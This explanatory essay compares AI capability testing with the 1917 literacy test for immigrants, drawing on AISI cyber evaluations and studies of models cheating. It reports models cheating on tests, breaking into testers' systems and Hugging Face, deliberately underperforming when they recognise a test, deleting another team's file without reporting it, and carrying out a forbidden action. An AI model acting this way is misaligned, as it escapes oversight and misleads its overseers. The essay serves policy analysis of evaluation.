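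Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the results of such a test on 1 December 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not planted any route in for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in without human help on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

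Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A model with a 78 per cent success rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher than 78 per cent.

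Thesis9 also cautions that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security staff were watching the network, and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. A well-run company might have noticed the attack and stopped it. These conditions raise doubts about how well the ability would carry over to a real network, but the testers did see the model break into one.

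An inspector at Ellis Island learned nothing about a newcomer's ability to commit burglary from hearing the newcomer read a psalm. Watching the newcomer open a locked safe on request would have given him evidence of that ability, comparable to what a capability evaluation shows about an AI model.

### High scores and low scores

A low score is much weaker evidence than a high one. If a model failed all 12 attempts, by the same arithmetic its success rate would probably be below about 22 per cent, but only with the prompts, tools and time that the testers had given it. An attacker might have better prompts and tools, or more time. Some models can also score below their ability because they can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

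Suppose half of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test gives a high score to 60 per cent of the dangerous models but only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Harmless models rarely score high because the test requires them to complete a break-in, which they generally can't do.

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 300 | 200 |
| Harmless models | 5 | 495 |
| Share that are dangerous | 98% | 29% |

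Before the test, a gatekeeper would put the chance that a model was dangerous at 50 per cent. A high score raises this to near certainty, but a low score reduces it only to 29 per cent, which is still far too high to justify releasing a model that could do great harm.

Officials could learn much less from the reading test than from the invented one. Suppose one immigrant in ten were a criminal and one model in ten were dangerous. An immigrant who failed the reading test would have only about a 15 per cent chance of being a criminal, while a model that scored high on the invented test would have an 87 per cent chance of being dangerous.

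That comparison depends on harmless models almost never getting a high score, but some score higher than their skill warrants. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks. On average the models passed 41.5 per cent of them, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. A common way to cheat was to find a published answer instead of working one out, which the US standards agency NIST calls solution contamination. Counting every pass would have overestimated the models' skill at these tasks by more than half. Testers can correct for this by checking how the model reached each answer, as Kouremetis did.

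However, a gatekeeper should not be too relieved to find that a model cheated. Some of the models in this study looked for answers in the testers' systems, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. A model that gets its score by breaking into another system has not shown the ability being tested, but breaking in is itself an ability that is at least as worrying.

### Passing has opposite results

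The 1917 test excluded immigrants who failed it, whereas capability-based limits restrict access to AI models that pass tests of dangerous abilities. If abilities rise generally and the cutoffs stay fixed, the literacy test excludes fewer people over time, while the capability limits apply to more models.

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that roughly describes people's heights. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. If the average is *μ*, the cutoff *c* and the standard deviation *σ*, then

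share passing = Φ((*μ* − *c*) / *σ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its average. The table applies this to 1,000 immigrants and 1,000 models.

| Average score, compared with the cutoff | Share passing | Immigrants stopped | Models restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below | 16% | 841 | 159 |
| Half a standard deviation below | 31% | 691 | 309 |
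| At the cutoff | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| Half a standard deviation above | 69% | 309 | 691 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 84% | 159 | 841 |

Over time, the literacy test weakens from a near-ban on immigration to a minor obstacle, while the capability limit comes to cover most AI models instead of a few exceptional ones.

With AI this can happen quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI test, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks, and within eight months two models had beaten the hardest. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". If a government had restricted every model able to complete the April test, the restriction would have applied to only one model at first,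 but would presumably now apply to both Astra models and any others that had caught up.

Rising scores also mean different things in the two cases. The literacy test stopped fewer people as more Europeans learned to read, but nobody had reason to think the newcomers' characters had changed. When more models complete a break-in during testing, more of them have the ability to break in, and restricting more of them may be the right response.

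A cutoff that was sensible in April could also be too strict by December, because a model with the same score can do less damage if companies have repaired the flaws in their networks. A gatekeeper would then have good reason to raise the cutoff. But developers would ask for a higher one whether or not the danger had fallen, because they want to sell their models. In the 1920s, Congress faced the opposite pressure, from people who thought the existing test was too weak.

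Trusted access works like immigration control in that an applicant who passes gets in. Compute cutoffs are a mixed case because they become both too strict and too lax over time.

### Learning to pass and learning to fail

Preparing for the literacy test gave an immigrant a useful skill, and no immigrant had any reason to pretend to be illiterate.

An AI developer that wants to avoid restrictions benefits from a low score on a capability test. It can earn one honestly by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which makes the model safer. It can also get one by testing half-heartedly or by training the model to fail. An official who receives only the score cannot tell which of these the developer did.

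The model may have a similar incentive. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* suggests that a model may underperform if it recognises that a high score could lead to more scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal. A developer can therefore run a test in good faith and still get a score that is too low.

Commercial pressure partly works against this. Customers pay for models that are good at programming, and a model that understands software well enough to repair it can often attack it too. If a company advertises a model as excellent at programming but reports that it is very bad at hacking, officials have an obvious reason to repeat the test. This check is less useful in biology, where few customers would notice if a model lacked the most dangerous knowledge.

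Outside testers help more generally, since a body such as AISI does not lose sales when a model scores highly. The literacy test needed outsiders to stop inspectors from failing people unfairly, whereas with limits on AI access the greater worry is that a tester will make it too easy for a model to score low.

### Ability is not conduct

Many supporters of the literacy test wanted to judge character but tested an ability instead. Capability-based limits on AI models also test ability. That is reasonable if the fear is that a criminal will misuse a model, because the criminal supplies the bad intentions and needs only a capable model without effective safeguards. If the fear is that a model will do harm on its own, how the model behaves matters as well.

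Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of conduct. Gray Swan gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, including by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

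*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest share among 20 models. The highest was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Astra broke into AISI's hardest network on every attempt, and it also cheated less than any other model. A gatekeeper who looked only at hacking ability would restrict it more tightly than almost any other model, even though it would be the most trusted if judged only on conduct. Officials at Ellis Island had seen a similar mismatch between ability and conduct in the deported communists who could read several languages.

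Judging models by the company that made them, much as Lodge judged immigrants by nationality, would put some models in the wrong order. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, compared with 8 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Judging by company would also be unnecessary, since anyone can look up the result for a particular model.

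Small differences in this ranking mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

A conduct test is still a proxy, because it uses cheating on office tasks to predict what a model might do when more is at stake. There is some evidence that the two are connected. Faisal reports an Anthropic finding from August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But conduct also varies with circumstances. When Kouremetis gave the models increasingly strict instructions not to cheat, the rate of cheating fell from 33 to 8.5 per cent, although an instruction of this kind made four models cheat more often.

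Testers can also miss cheating. AISI used an automated monitor to look for it in its own hacking tests, and treats the figures as lower bounds. A low cheating rate, like a low capability score, is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. A model that knows the rules may still break them. The Decoder describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about a forbidden action and then carrying it out anyway.

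Conduct tests cannot replace capability tests, because the harm a model does depends on both its conduct and its capability. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that even if the cheating rate stays constant, more capable models could do more damage and be harder to catch. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as Astra, but if each instance of cheating by Astra could do 100 times as much damage, Astra would still be more dangerous to leave unsupervised.

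Developers can at least measure a model's abilities separately from its character. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model's abilities in fields such as cyberattack in one part and its tendency to cheat or overreach in another. The 1917 law also had separate rules for character, which let officials exclude convicted criminals whether or not they could read. The reading test was even less useful as a test of character because officials already had better evidence about some of the people it was meant to exclude.

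### Testing a model and testing a person

Testers can copy a model and test it as often as they like. Kouremetis ran each of the 22 models on each of the 23 tasks under three sets of instructions, 1,518 runs in all. An inspector could not have done this with an immigrant, who would have remembered the first attempt and might have been tired or frightened by the third. Repetition removes much of the luck from a result, but it does not correct a bad test, since a thousand runs with weak tools will still underestimate a model.

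There are also far fewer models than there were immigrants. Gray Swan's tracker covers just 78. Inspectors had only a few minutes for each newcomer, but a gatekeeper can spend weeks on each model and use more evidence than a test on a slip of paper could provide. The case for a crude test is therefore weaker than it was at a busy port.

But copying also makes each mistake more serious. An inspector who wrongly admitted a dangerous immigrant let in one person, but if a developer wrongly releases a dangerous model, thousands of people may be misusing copies of it that same day. An error rate that would be acceptable at Ellis Island could be much too high for a handful of models that each have millions of users.

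Some of these mistakes are permanent, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. By contrast, the government could deport people who turned out not to be able to read, and Anthropic could switch off Fable 5. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's cheating test did not behave especially well, cheating in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs.

The two policies also differ in whom a wrong refusal harms. When officials wrongly turned away an immigrant in 1917, they mostly harmed the person who had failed the test, though families and employers lost something too, whereas a developer or government that wrongly withholds a model mostly harms people who never took a test. The blacksmith whom officials sent back could at least learn to read and try again, but a student who lost access to Fable 5 in June could do nothing to get it back.

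These losses are also harder to see. Wallis could describe the blacksmith and his family, and readers could judge whether the country was safer without him. Nobody can name the patients whom doctors would have treated better with a model that was never released. The developer will complain about a wrong refusal, but mainly in proportion to its lost sales. A rural clinic that could pay only a few dollars a month might lose a great deal but hardly figure in that complaint.
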